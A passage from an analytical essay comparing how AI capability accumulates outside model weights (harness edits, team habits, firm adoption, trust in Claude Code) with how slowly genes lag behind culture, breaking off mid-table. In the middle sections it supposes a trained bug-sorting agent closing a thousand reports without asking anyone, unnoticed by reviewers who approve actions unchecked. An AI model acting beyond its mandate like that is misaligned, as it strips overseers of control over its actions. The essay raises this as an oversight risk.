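Training can also add capability that harness edits alone did not produce. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (*SIA*, 2026) let one agent improve both the harness and the weights of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent edited the harness until progress stalled, then switched to reinforcement learning.

On a test of matching Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges, harness edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training raised it to 70.1%. On a task of writing fast code for a graphics chip, the harness loop stalled at a running time of 12,483 microseconds, and training cut it to 1,017. On a task of cleaning up noisy genetic measurements, harness edits raised the score from 0.048 to 0.241, and training raised it to 0.289.

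The legal result is probably too high, because the training rewarded programs for their scores on the same test cases used for the final figure. The genetic result came from two lines of code that round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The loop had missed those lines, but a programmer could have added them to the harness in a minute, so the gain didn't require changing the weights. Hebbar and colleagues also kept the improved harness in place after training, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the earlier gain moved into the weights.

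*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a geometry problem about spreading 11 points across a triangle. With the weights frozen, the best score levelled off at 0.0219, but it reached 0.0361 when the weights changed along with the harness. A loop that stalls with fixed weights may therefore start improving again if the weights are updated.

### What this does to v and g

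The lag calculation treated v, the accumulation rate, as constant. If gains on a job level off, v for that job falls towards zero. If the bug-sorting agent gains one unit a day for 40 days and then stops, its gap can never exceed 40 units, compared with the peak of 148 in the worked example. Once a data cutoff has passed those 40 days, each release that corrects half of the backlog halves the gap. The total then keeps growing only if the company gives its agents new jobs or a new model makes further progress possible on old ones.

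The share of uncorrected capability that survives each release should be a separate quantity. In the worked example, all of it survived. If only 80% did, as on ITBench, the peak would fall from 148 units to about 111. The change matters most for the hidden tenth of the backlog, which grew by 0.1 units a day without limit in the example. If a fifth of it disappeared every 44 days, it would level off at 22 units. A company that repairs its harness after every switch would keep more than 80%, so its hidden backlog would level off higher.

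The training experiments put an upper limit on g, the correction share. On the planning tasks, training recovered 95% of the smaller model's harness gain and slightly more than all of the larger model's. It recovered 68% when one model had to learn three types of task, and nothing for the extra web page. The 82 training runs show that a developer may not need much data, but it does need runs in a form it can use. If it had usable runs for a random tenth of the backlog at each release, g would be at most about 0.1, and the peak in the worked example would be 500 units.

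Even a complete transfer into the weights might not count as correction. Tian and colleagues chose runs by the quality of the plans. If a developer chose the bug-sorting agent's runs by how many reports it closed correctly, it could train the next model to close a thousand at once without asking anyone. The developer would have trained the capability into the model without training the model in when to use it.

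## How fast organisations and groups of agents learn to use a model

The company can get more out of the bug-sorting agent even if it leaves the model and harness unchanged from May onwards. Suppose that in May a manager checks every label before the programmers see it. By July she checks one in ten, lets the agent work overnight, and spends the time saved on reports that need a call to the customer. The agent sorts no better than before, but the company handles more bugs. The gain comes from people's habits and how they divide the work, so a developer who read the agent's files would find little trace of it.

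### What a team accumulates

Shared instructions are the easiest part to measure, because programmers usually keep them beside their code, where every change is dated. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examines the edit history of about 2,300 instruction files. The median gap between edits was about a day for files written for Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and almost three days for GitHub's Copilot. The files mostly grow. Of 100 edits the researchers read, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any.

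Making an instruction file longer doesn't necessarily make it better. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites an experiment in which instruction files added over 20% to an agent's running cost without generally helping it complete more tasks. Instructions also go out of date as the code changes, which some researchers call context rot. Many teams write no instructions at all; *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census in which only 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub projects had instructions for agents.

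A team also keeps its tool connections and permissions. Once one programmer has connected the agent to the test system, colleagues can usually reuse the connection. A rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking also applies to later sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June, with the share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, it grows by about eight points between one Opus release and the next.

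People develop habits about what to check. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to take a particular action but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found a similar split. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even someone who reviews code carefully could therefore miss an action that doesn't change the code, such as closing a thousand bug reports.

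Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and list who had made each important decision. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%. New models came out during those months, so these changes can't be attributed to users' learning alone.

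### Longer runs in Claude Code

The best-known evidence that people learn to trust an agent comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from its API and from Claude Code. In the API data, it could see individual actions by many companies' agents but couldn't reliably join them into sessions. In Claude Code, it could follow a whole session and time each turn, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

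The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Experienced users also supervised differently. Claude Code at the time required approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

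These figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions got there within five months, averaging about five a day. From the start, these people may have been more willing than most to let an agent run. If so, part of the rise comes from which users kept using the product, and individual users changed less than the averages did.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more independence than users give them. It argues that if better weights alone had caused the longer runs, the 99.9th percentile of run length would have jumped at each release, but it rose smoothly. Results from Anthropic's own staff also support this conclusion. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

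Anthropic also mentions an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with the length of a 45-minute turn. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while a turn's length is the time the model takes. If a model did five hours of human work in 40 minutes, the difference between the two figures wouldn't indicate unused capability.

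The smooth rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average and users take weeks to switch models, so even a release that made long runs much easier could produce a gradual rise. The staff results don't separate the causes either, because Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, during the period they cover.

A change in who uses the product could have the same effect. Suppose heavy users account for 1% of turns, 5% of their turns last more than 45 minutes, and nobody else's do. Then 0.05% of all turns are that long, and the 99.9th percentile is below 45 minutes. If heavy users' share grows to 2% of turns, the percentile reaches 45 minutes even though nobody has changed their habits. Growth in the number of users can also lower the figure. It fell after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to more narrowly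 defined work. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, describes a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out in February, which would suggest that the new model's weights mattered.

The product also changed. Across the harness releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested, tokens per task rose by over 70% without a matching gain in success. An update could therefore make an agent work longer without anyone trusting it more or getting more from it. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In this mode, a program checks each action instead of asking the user, so longer uninterrupted runs after that date may just reflect the new default.

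Even if the overhang is real, training may already have covered capabilities that users haven't tried. A developer may have trained a model on six-hour tasks long before most customers gave it one. A customer who then assigns such a task adds to the backlog only if the new way of working creates a situation that training left out, such as an agent working with broad permissions while nobody reads its steps.

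### Longer runs on newer models

Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, also has data from Claude Code, and its *AI Agent Autonomy* separates the longest turns by model. For Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes during two months of use in spring 2026. For Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes while people were first trying the model. Jellyfish infers that longer runs come with the latest models. If users were steadily learning to trust the agent, the figure for Opus 4.6 should have risen too.

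But the figure for Opus 4.7 had settled near 90 minutes by late April, which is within the range for the older model. The earlier rise could have occurred because the most ambitious users tried the new model first. There would also have been few turns on it early on, so a handful of very long ones could have moved the figure a lot. Jellyfish's line for Opus 4.7 begins in mid-March, about a month before the public release, so some of the data may come from customers with early access, or the dates may be wrong.

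Jellyfish counts waiting time as part of a turn. One agent was recorded as running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test to finish. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing. Turns in the longest group produced about 20 times as many saved code changes as turns in the shortest group, but they lasted far more than 20 times as long as the median turn.

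In *SWE-chat* (2026), a third collection of real Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted 55 minutes. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. Very long runs are rare in all three collections, so we can learn from them about the most ambitious uses but not much about the ordinary customer.

### How to separate better models from better users

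*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) estimates how much of an improvement in results came from a newer model and how much from the prompts people wrote for it. Participants wrote prompts to reproduce an image, using either an older or a newer image generator, and adapted their prompts to the one they had. The researchers later ran the saved prompts on both models to separate the two effects.

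A company could do the same with an agent. It would save its instructions, permissions and typical assignments in March and again in July, then run both sets on the old and new models:

| Practices | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| March | Starting point | Gain from the weights |
| July | Gain from what people learned | Both gains, and any extra from combining them |

If the July practices improve results on the old model, people have learned something that didn't depend on new weights. If they help only on the new model, the release made the learning possible. The runs should be scored by how much work they complete rather than by their length, since a longer run may just be slower.

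A replay can't reproduce a person noticing a mistake halfway through and stepping in. To include such interventions, a developer could give new weights to a random half of its users, keep the rest of the product the same for everyone, and compare the two groups for a few months. If Anthropic's explanation is right, users who stay on the old model should keep finding larger jobs it can finish. If new weights are the main cause, those users' progress should stall until they switch.

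Neither Anthropic's study nor Jellyfish's makes this comparison. Other evidence suggests that people differ in how much work they delegate to a model, whatever it can do. Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. In Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning's study of 199 startup founders, as summarised by Buteau, delegation depended as much on founders' willingness to delegate as on what they believed AI could do. Runs most plausibly became longer because new weights make larger jobs possible and users then take weeks or months to discover which ones.

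### Why most firms are slow

Firms have far more to change than one programmer does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected larger effects over the next three years, but predicted a productivity gain of only 1.4%.

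People can use a product more without learning to use it well. Fortune (2026) cites a survey of nearly 14,000 workers in which regular use of AI rose by 13% in 2025 while confidence in its usefulness fell by 18%. Spending can also rise much faster than results. Pardinas (2026), in *The State of AI*, finds that the cost of AI for a typical software engineer at a typical company rose from about $5 a month to $81 in ten months. But Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), which draws on 670 companies, finds that faster coding was not leading to faster delivery. If a programmer writes a feature in one day instead of four but it then waits two weeks for review, the customer hardly notices the difference. Jellyfish sells tools for finding such delays, so it has an interest in this result.

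Computers were similarly slow to raise measured productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives, see a comparable paradox with AI. They describe its adoption as widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of paid subscriptions. They think gains in measured productivity are probably delayed because the revenue has yet to arrive.

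They also found that, unlike with earlier technologies, the typical firm has bought little new equipment. A firm can take out a subscription in an afternoon, so AI could spread faster than computers did. The slow part would then be changing jobs, approvals and responsibilities. However, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, apparently another version of the same survey, reports existing gains in labour productivity, which executives expected to grow in 2026, especially in finance and highly skilled services.

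Some of the reorganisation is happening in new firms. Researchers at the Wharton business school interviewed people at 20 game studios. Only three were organised into small teams built around AI, and all three had worked that way since they were founded. *AI-Native Firms* compares startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI startups had 25% fewer staff, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, but investors valued the two groups similarly. If established firms can't make such changes, the changes will spread through the economy only as new firms grow.

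### The fastest learners

Some teams improve much faster. A product manager at one of the studios in the Wharton interviews used AI to retrieve data that had previously required another team's help. At first 70% to 80% of the queries failed, but failures fell to 5% over several months as the shared documents filled with explanations. This is one person's account of one job, and the model may have changed during that time, but it is consistent with the harness experiments, where job-specific information also helped.

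The strongest evidence for firms comes from *Mapping AI into Production*, a randomised experiment on 515 fast-growing startups by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning. They showed a random group of the startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and that group found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. The experiment ran within a three-month online programme for startups, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. Both groups could buy the same models throughout, so better models can't explain the difference.

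The researchers say the firms had not solved the "mapping problem" of finding where in a business AI is worth using. The result implies that a firm can close some of the gap in weeks if someone shows it what others have done. But a count of uses doesn't measure how valuable each one is, and a startup with a dozen people can change its routines more easily than a bank.

Individual users appear to learn more slowly. Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) compared conversations from a single week in February, using Claude to judge whether each had succeeded. People who had joined at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and 4 after Anthropic also controlled for country, model and type of use. Because the conversations all came from the same week, model improvements over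 time can't explain most of the difference. But early joiners may have been different from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Even if learning explains the whole difference, it is small compared with the 35 points that harness edits added on one benchmark, though the benchmark and the report measure success differently.

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than practice with the tool. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 coding sessions, people who seemed to be novices at the task achieved success confirmed within the session, for example by passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. A company might therefore gain more by giving the agent to someone who already knows the job than by waiting for a beginner to get better at prompting.

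### When agents learn from each other

Agents that share a memory can avoid much of this delay. When a programmer finds a better way to use an agent, colleagues have to hear about it and decide to try it, but a lesson stored by one agent can be loaded by the others on their next run. A wrong lesson, such as the IBM agents' rule about page lengths, can spread just as easily.

Large groups of agents can also divide up a job. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a system at Cursor that coordinated thousands of agents and ran for a week without stopping. The agents wrote most of the code for an experimental web browser. In a METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI's agents shared information and built on each other's work during an evaluation, and within days reached results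 that they probably couldn't have reached alone.

The 57-day average between Opus releases is a useful comparison for the timescales below.

| Level | What accumulates | Signs of fast change | Signs of slow change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Findings and corrections in one transcript | Median turns of 20 to 45 seconds (SWE-chat, Anthropic) | The longest one in a thousand turns last about an hour or more, and anything not stored disappears at the end |
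| Team | Instructions, tool connections, permissions and review habits | Edits to instructions about a day apart (*Agent READMEs*) | Several months to cut query failures from 70–80% to 5% (Wharton) |
| Firm | New uses for AI, changed jobs and responsibilities | 44% more uses found, within a three-month programme (*Mapping AI into Production*) | Over 80% of firms report no effect on jobs or productivity in three years (Yotzov and colleagues) |
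| Economy | Adoption across firms and regions, and new kinds of firm | British firms' use of AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025, as AI News reports | 5 to 9 years until American states use Claude about equally per person, at the current rate (Anthropic) |

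## How far genes lag behind culture

Even the slowest of these changes, the spread of AI use across the American states, should take less than half a human generation. A useful gene variant usually needs hundreds of generations to become common, and the customs that made it useful may change several times before then.

### How long a variant takes to spread

People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and a gene can come in different versions, called variants. Suppose 1% of the copies of a gene in a population are a variant that helps people survive some disease. Biologists write the variant's advantage as s. If s is 0.05, helpful copies leave 105 copies in the next generation for every 100 left by the same number of ordinary copies.

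The odds are easier to follow than the percentage. At the start there is 1 helpful copy for every 99 ordinary ones, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1 + s. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by about s per generation. Going from a share p0 to a share p1 takes this many generations:

t = (1/s) ln[p1(1 − p0) / (p0(1 − p1))]

When a variant rises from 1% to 50%, the expression in square brackets is 99, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. With s = 0.05, the rise takes about 92 generations, or about 2,500 years at 27 years per generation. The rise from 50% to 99% takes just as long.

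An advantage of 5% is unusually large. With an advantage of 1%, the same rise in frequency from 1% to 50% takes 460 generations, or about 12,400 years. The calculation also leaves out the time a new mutation takes to reach 1%. In a population of 10,000 people, a new mutation begins as one copy in 20,000, and even with a 5% advantage it needs about 106 generations to reach 1%. Most new mutations, including helpful ones, disappear by chance long before then.

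### Milk and the adults who could not digest it

The best-studied human case is milk digestion. Babies break down lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Other mammals stop making it after weaning, and so do most people. A genetic variant common in Europe keeps lactase production going for life, a trait called lactase persistence.

*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed et al., 2022) collected results from 6,899 animal-fat residues in pottery from 554 sites to find out when people began using milk. The carbon in milk fat has a different chemical signature from that in other animal fat, so the residues can show whether a pot once held milk. The paper compared the dates of milk use with DNA from about 1,770 ancient people.

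The oldest known milk residues come from north-west Anatolia and date to the seventh millennium BC. The first farmers in Europe brought dairying with them, and it was widespread from the start, though almost none of them could digest lactose as adults. The earliest known carrier of the variant that lets adults digest it lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant became reasonably common only by about 2000 BC. That was at least 4,000 years, or more than 140 generations, after dairying began. The formula accounts for only part of this delay, because the mutation had to arise first and thousands of years may then have passed before it gave its carriers much of an advantage.

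Evershed and colleagues estimate that the lactase persistence variant had an advantage of 1.1% to 1.7% per generation across all the regions they studied. Regional estimates are less certain. In the British Isles, where the variant now makes up about three quarters of copies, the estimate ranges from 1% to 6.3%, which means the rise from 1% to 50% of copies could have taken anywhere from 2,000 to 13,000 years. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (Irving-Pease and colleagues, 2024) puts the advantage at 1.9% and finds that the variant began to rise about 6,000 years ago.

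Other studies of ancient DNA disagree about the timing of selection. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (2026) finds strong selection until about 100 generations ago, followed by a decline. *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* (2024) detects selection only in the historical period, not in the Bronze or Iron Age. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement, because a test that looks for traces of a variant's rapid spread will miss the variant while it is still rare. A lag of 4,000 years is a reasonable minimum for the time from dairying to a common variant, but it doesn't show for how much of that time selection was acting.

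Migration complicates the dates further, because a variant can become common in a region when its carriers move there. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* finds that in South Asia, the share of ancestry from Eurasian steppe herders explains almost all the differences between groups in how common the variant is.

### How culture changes the pressure on genes

Evershed and colleagues found that milk use, measured by the amount of milk residue, predicted the variant's rise no better than a constant advantage did. Among about 333,000 living British people they studied, 92% of those without the variant mainly drank cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it. The variant made almost no difference to how long these people lived or how many children they had.

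Evershed and colleagues suggest that lactose was dangerous mainly to people who were already starving or sick, which may explain why the ability to digest it spread so quickly even though that ability matters so little now. Diarrhoea is unpleasant for a healthy adult but can kill someone who is starving, and a failed harvest would have driven people to drink fresh milk when other food ran out. Infection could have had a similar effect, because people who were already losing fluid would have lost more.

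To test these ideas, they used swings in population size as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for infection. The DNA record was 689 times as probable if selection followed the population swings as it was if the variant's advantage stayed constant, and 284 times as probable if selection followed settlement density. Both measures are indirect. Sunlight also predicts the variant's spread, which fits an older theory that milk helped northerners absorb calcium. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* (Le and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of selection in the same period on genes connected with vitamin D, which supports that theory. But sunlight varies with latitude, as do many other things, including distance from the variant's origin.

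On the famine and infection account, culture strengthened the selection pressure, because dairying put lactose in adults' diets and farming villages crowded people together with animals and germs. Culture could also weaken the pressure, since fermenting milk into cheese or yoghurt removes much of the lactose and let people live off their herds without the variant. According to *Precision nutrition across climates*, Central Asian herders eat a lot of dairy food but don't have lactase persistence. In China, where the variant is very rare, milk consumption has risen more than 25-fold in five decades. In that time, less than two generations, even a 5% advantage would raise a variant's frequency only from 1% to 1.1%.

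Milk is one of many cases of genes responding to culture. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) examined DNA from 15,836 ancient people and found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably made a variant steadily more or less common over the past ten thousand years. The paper estimates that the true number is at least 3,800. Selection on traits connected with blood and immunity was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, perhaps because of new diets, larger populations and closer contact with animals.

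They respond slowly, however. Outside one immune region, the median advantage at these places was 0.86%. Akbari and colleagues count time in units of two generations, so a given s acts half as fast as in the formula above.

| Case | Advantage, s | Generations from 1% to 50% | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 92 | 2,500 |
| Milk digestion (Irving-Pease and colleagues) | 1.9% | 237 | 6,600 |
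| Milk digestion (Evershed and colleagues) | 1.1–1.7% | 270–418 | 7,600–11,700 |
| Median detected variant (Akbari and colleagues) | 0.86% per two generations | 1,069 | 31,000 |

Few selection pressures last for 31,000 years. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the strength of selection must have changed over time at many of these places in the genome, and that in some it reversed. Between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, selection raised one variant of an immune gene called TYK2 from almost nothing to about 9%. Over the last 3,000 years, selection has reduced it to about 3%, probably because tuberculosis had become common and people with two copies of the variant are very vulnerable to the disease.

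### Measuring the speed of culture

The milk example gives the delay for one gene. A broader comparison requires measuring the rates of cultural and biological change in the same unit. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 rates from archaeology with 503 from animals. The archaeological rates are for the dimensions of objects, such as the width of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the length of houses. The animal rates are for the sizes of body parts in living and fossil populations. The paper measures both in darwins, where one darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.7) per million years.

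Such rates depend heavily on the time between measurements. Suppose a bird's beak gets 4% deeper over a drought year, then loses 3% of that depth over the next nine years. Measurements taken just before and after the drought would give a rate of about 39,000 darwins, while measurements taken only at the start and end of the ten years would give fewer than 900. Both rates are correct, but the second doesn't reflect the reversal. Traits also tend to settle within limits, so dividing their total change by more years gives a lower rate.

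Archaeologists can usually date recent objects, such as pots and arrowheads, more closely than ancient ones, so they measure recent changes over shorter intervals. This makes recent culture seem to have changed faster than ancient culture, even if the pace was the same. For the same reason, comparing fifty years of car design with a million years of fossils would produce an enormous ratio between their rates of change.

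Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the two at equal intervals:

| Time between measurements | Typical change in animal bodies | Typical change in technologies | Technologies' rate divided by animals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| One year | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 6.2% | 42% | 5.7 |

Culture changes faster than animal bodies over the same span of time, but by much less than most people would guess. The gap is wider per generation, because many of the animals in Perreault's comparison have short lives and go through many generations in one human generation. Counting a human generation as 20 years, his fitted lines imply that technologies change roughly 40 times as much per generation as animal bodies do. That figure is rough because some of the error ranges printed with it don't match their significance levels.

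Perreault's estimate may also be too low. When a style of pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the local potters changed their methods or other people moved in, so the sample probably misses some of the fastest changes. How fast arrowheads change in width may also be a poor guide to how fast laws or languages change.

A 2020 study by Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues seemed to contradict him. According to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), they followed American pop songs from 1960 to 2010, novels from 1840 to 1890, articles in the *British Medical Journal* from 1960 to 2008, and cars sold in the United States from 1950 to 2010. They measured traits such as the songs' musical content and the cars' size, and compared how fast these changed with the rate of change in a dozen animal populations, including Darwin's finches.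 Most of the cultural traits changed about as fast as the animals did.

The choice of animals explains much of this. Biologists had studied those populations hoping to see them evolve within decades, and Scientific American reports that the team itself considered their rate of evolution close to the upper limit for living things. Perreault told Inside Science that the animals' generations last about a year. He thinks the useful comparison is between cultural change and evolution in a species that lives as long as we do.

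Leroi replied that a song also has a generation of about a year, the time it takes for another musician to hear it and release something it inspired. He agreed that even the slowest-changing of the cultural products changed faster than human biology. The two studies differ mainly in how they measure time. Leroi's measure suits a comparison of songs and moths as things that are copied with variation. Perreault's is the right one for the lag between human genes and human culture, because people pass on their genes only by having children.

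The measured rate of cultural change also depends on which traits are counted. Lambert's team had no data on computers or phones, which Leroi expected to have changed very fast. Even within music, hits replace each other faster while their musical content drifts slowly. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that the number of albums reaching the top each year rose from about a dozen to about 40 over three decades. Cosmos' *Modern culture isn't evolving that quickly* quotes Lambert's team as attributing the slow drift to "some constraining force", and Leroi suspects that people like a moderate amount of novelty and reject more.

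### Pope's 100,000

Pope reached a far larger number by counting learning instead of objects. He assumed that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one adjustment to the population's genes in that time. He also assumed that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters lasting culture. That leaves about 120,000 adjustments for every genetic one, so he concluded that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do.

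One weak point in the ratio of 120,000 is that it assumes a single genetic adjustment per generation. Selection acts on the whole genome at once, and Akbari and colleagues' estimate of 3,800 selected places gives a rough idea of the scale. If all of them had been changing at the same time and each counted as a separate adjustment, the ratio would fall to about 30. However, Pope compared a whole population's genes with one person's brain. Counting everyone's brain would raise the ratio, although most of what people learn is the same, since every child has to learn to walk.

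His argument also assumes that a genetic adjustment and an adjustment in a brain are worth about the same, though he thought the brain's was probably worth more. One generation of selection certainly achieves very little, since a 5% advantage raises a variant's frequency from 1% to only 1.05%. But a genetic change has passed a test in many people's lives, while an adjustment in a brain may only record where someone left a cup.

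The result depends mostly on the fraction of what people learn that culture keeps. Pope offered one in 10,000 as a cautious assumption and gave no measurement for it. At one in a million, culture would be about 1,200 times faster than genes, and at one in a billion it would be about as fast as genes. The low end isn't absurd, because most of what a person learns in a day is of no use to anyone else.

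Perreault's factor of 40 shows how much the answer depends on what one counts. It doesn't refute Pope's figure of 100,000, because a pot's thickness can't increase 100,000-fold, however much its maker has learned. Pope's figure is an illustration, but the evidence supports his claim that human culture changes faster than human genes.

### Whether lost learning explains the human leap

Pope used the arithmetic to support his explanation of the human leap, which was that culture preserved learning that other animals lose when they die. Jan Kulveit, another researcher who writes about AI risk, thought this explanation was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on a good deal without genes. Parents teach their young or let them watch, mothers affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of monkeys' brains, about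 a tenth of the cells fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. Kulveit thought these cells let animals learn a great deal by imitation.

If evolution had so many ways around the bottleneck, it would be odd for such a large gain to have gone unused. Kulveit preferred a different explanation, that culture became a second evolutionary process. On his account, customs and techniques began to be copied from brain to brain and to compete with one another, and this search found fire, language and trade. He imagined a 128-bit magic spell that would give our ancestors a huge advantage. They could already pass on more than 128 bits, but they didn't know the right ones. Progress could jump suddenly when somebody discovered the spell, and a theory based on how much information people could pass on would not predict the jump.

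Pope answered that the animals were already passing on as much as they could. If a chimpanzee family can pass on only ten skills, it loses one whenever a member invents another, so it still has ten after a hundred generations. Learning from parents gives each generation a head start over what its genes supply, but the head start doesn't grow. If humans also started with ten skills but kept them all and added one per generation, they would have 110 after the same time.

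This means the arithmetic still holds, because fast learning can accumulate only if the channel has spare capacity. Kulveit's main question, how the human channel gained that capacity, remains open. A larger memory could have added it gradually, or the beginnings of language could have added it more abruptly, and human history would be a different sort of precedent in each case.

Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe a possible route from culture that spreads at the pace of genes to culture that spreads faster. Some dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, wear sponges on their beaks to search the sea floor for food. Daughters learn this from their mothers, and mothers who do it have more young. If that is why the habit is spreading, it spreads only as fast as the dolphins reproduce, much as a gene would. Improvements could accumulate this way,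 but slowly. When learners can choose whom to copy, a better way to make a spear can spread through a camp in a season, whether or not its inventor has children.

Birch and Heyes propose, as a hypothesis to test, that early humans first learned from their parents whom to watch, and later formed explicit rules, such as learning stoneworking from whoever makes the most symmetrical tools. In their account, genes supplied larger brains and longer childhoods, while culture produced much of the specialised skill in copying. If they are right, Kulveit was correct that animals have working channels outside their genes, and Pope was correct that animals didn't accumulate much quickly through these channels, though partly because of slowness and not only lack of room.

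### A gradual start

In *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*, Sterelny and Hiscock (2025) argue from archaeological evidence that no single mental advance separates people who could build on earlier discoveries from those who couldn't. In the African Middle Stone Age, which began about 300,000 years ago and faded out about 30,000 years ago, carefully prepared stone cores and tools with handles appeared early and spread widely. Many later inventions were local and vanished after a few thousand years. From about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago, people at one site in southern Africa made flasks from ostrich eggs and heated stone to work it into small cores. Later remains from the site look like those of neighbouring groups.

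Sterelny and Hiscock think that the loss of inventions had more to do with society than with brains. Larger and better-connected groups are more likely to keep an invention, because a skill that only a few people know can die with them. This suggests that the amount each generation could pass on to the next grew unevenly and sometimes shrank.

The record also contains bursts. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes long periods in which tools changed little, separated by short periods in which new kinds accumulated rapidly. There were smaller bursts within the long periods too. Whether this counts as gradual depends partly on the interval measured, as with Perreault's rates. A transition that took ten thousand years looks abrupt on a chart of the Middle Stone Age, but it lasted about 360 generations.

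Genes had plenty of time to respond to early cultural change, which was slow. The 200,000 years after the Middle Stone Age began span about 7,000 generations, and a gene variant with a 1% advantage takes only 460 generations to go from 1% to half of all copies of the gene. The same variant would not have spread that far in the last 10,000 years, or about 350 generations, during which people took up farming, writing and industry.

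## Whether the developers' lag resembles the genetic one

A human generation lasts about 27 years, while Anthropic releases a new Opus about every two months, so developers are far quicker than genes in calendar time. But AI systems also accumulate capability much faster than early farmers did, so a fairer measure is how much capability grows over one feedback cycle, 2^((d + T)/D).

The cycle lengths are reasonably well known, but the doubling time, D, is mostly guesswork. Some harness experiments found large gains, but none followed a working system through several doublings. The table below uses assumed doubling times of 60 days to two years for AI. For culture, it uses 10,000 years to represent the Stone Age, and 25 years, which is about how long an economy growing just under 3% a year takes to double.

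The last column also accounts for the correction share, g. The shares for AI are assumptions. For genes, a useful variant takes about 100 to 1,000 generations to go from 1% to half of all copies, so one generation of selection makes very roughly 1% to 0.1% of that change.

| Case | Feedback cycle | Doubling time, D | Growth per cycle | Correction per update, g | Total capability divided by the part training or selection has covered |
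|---|---|---|---|---|---|
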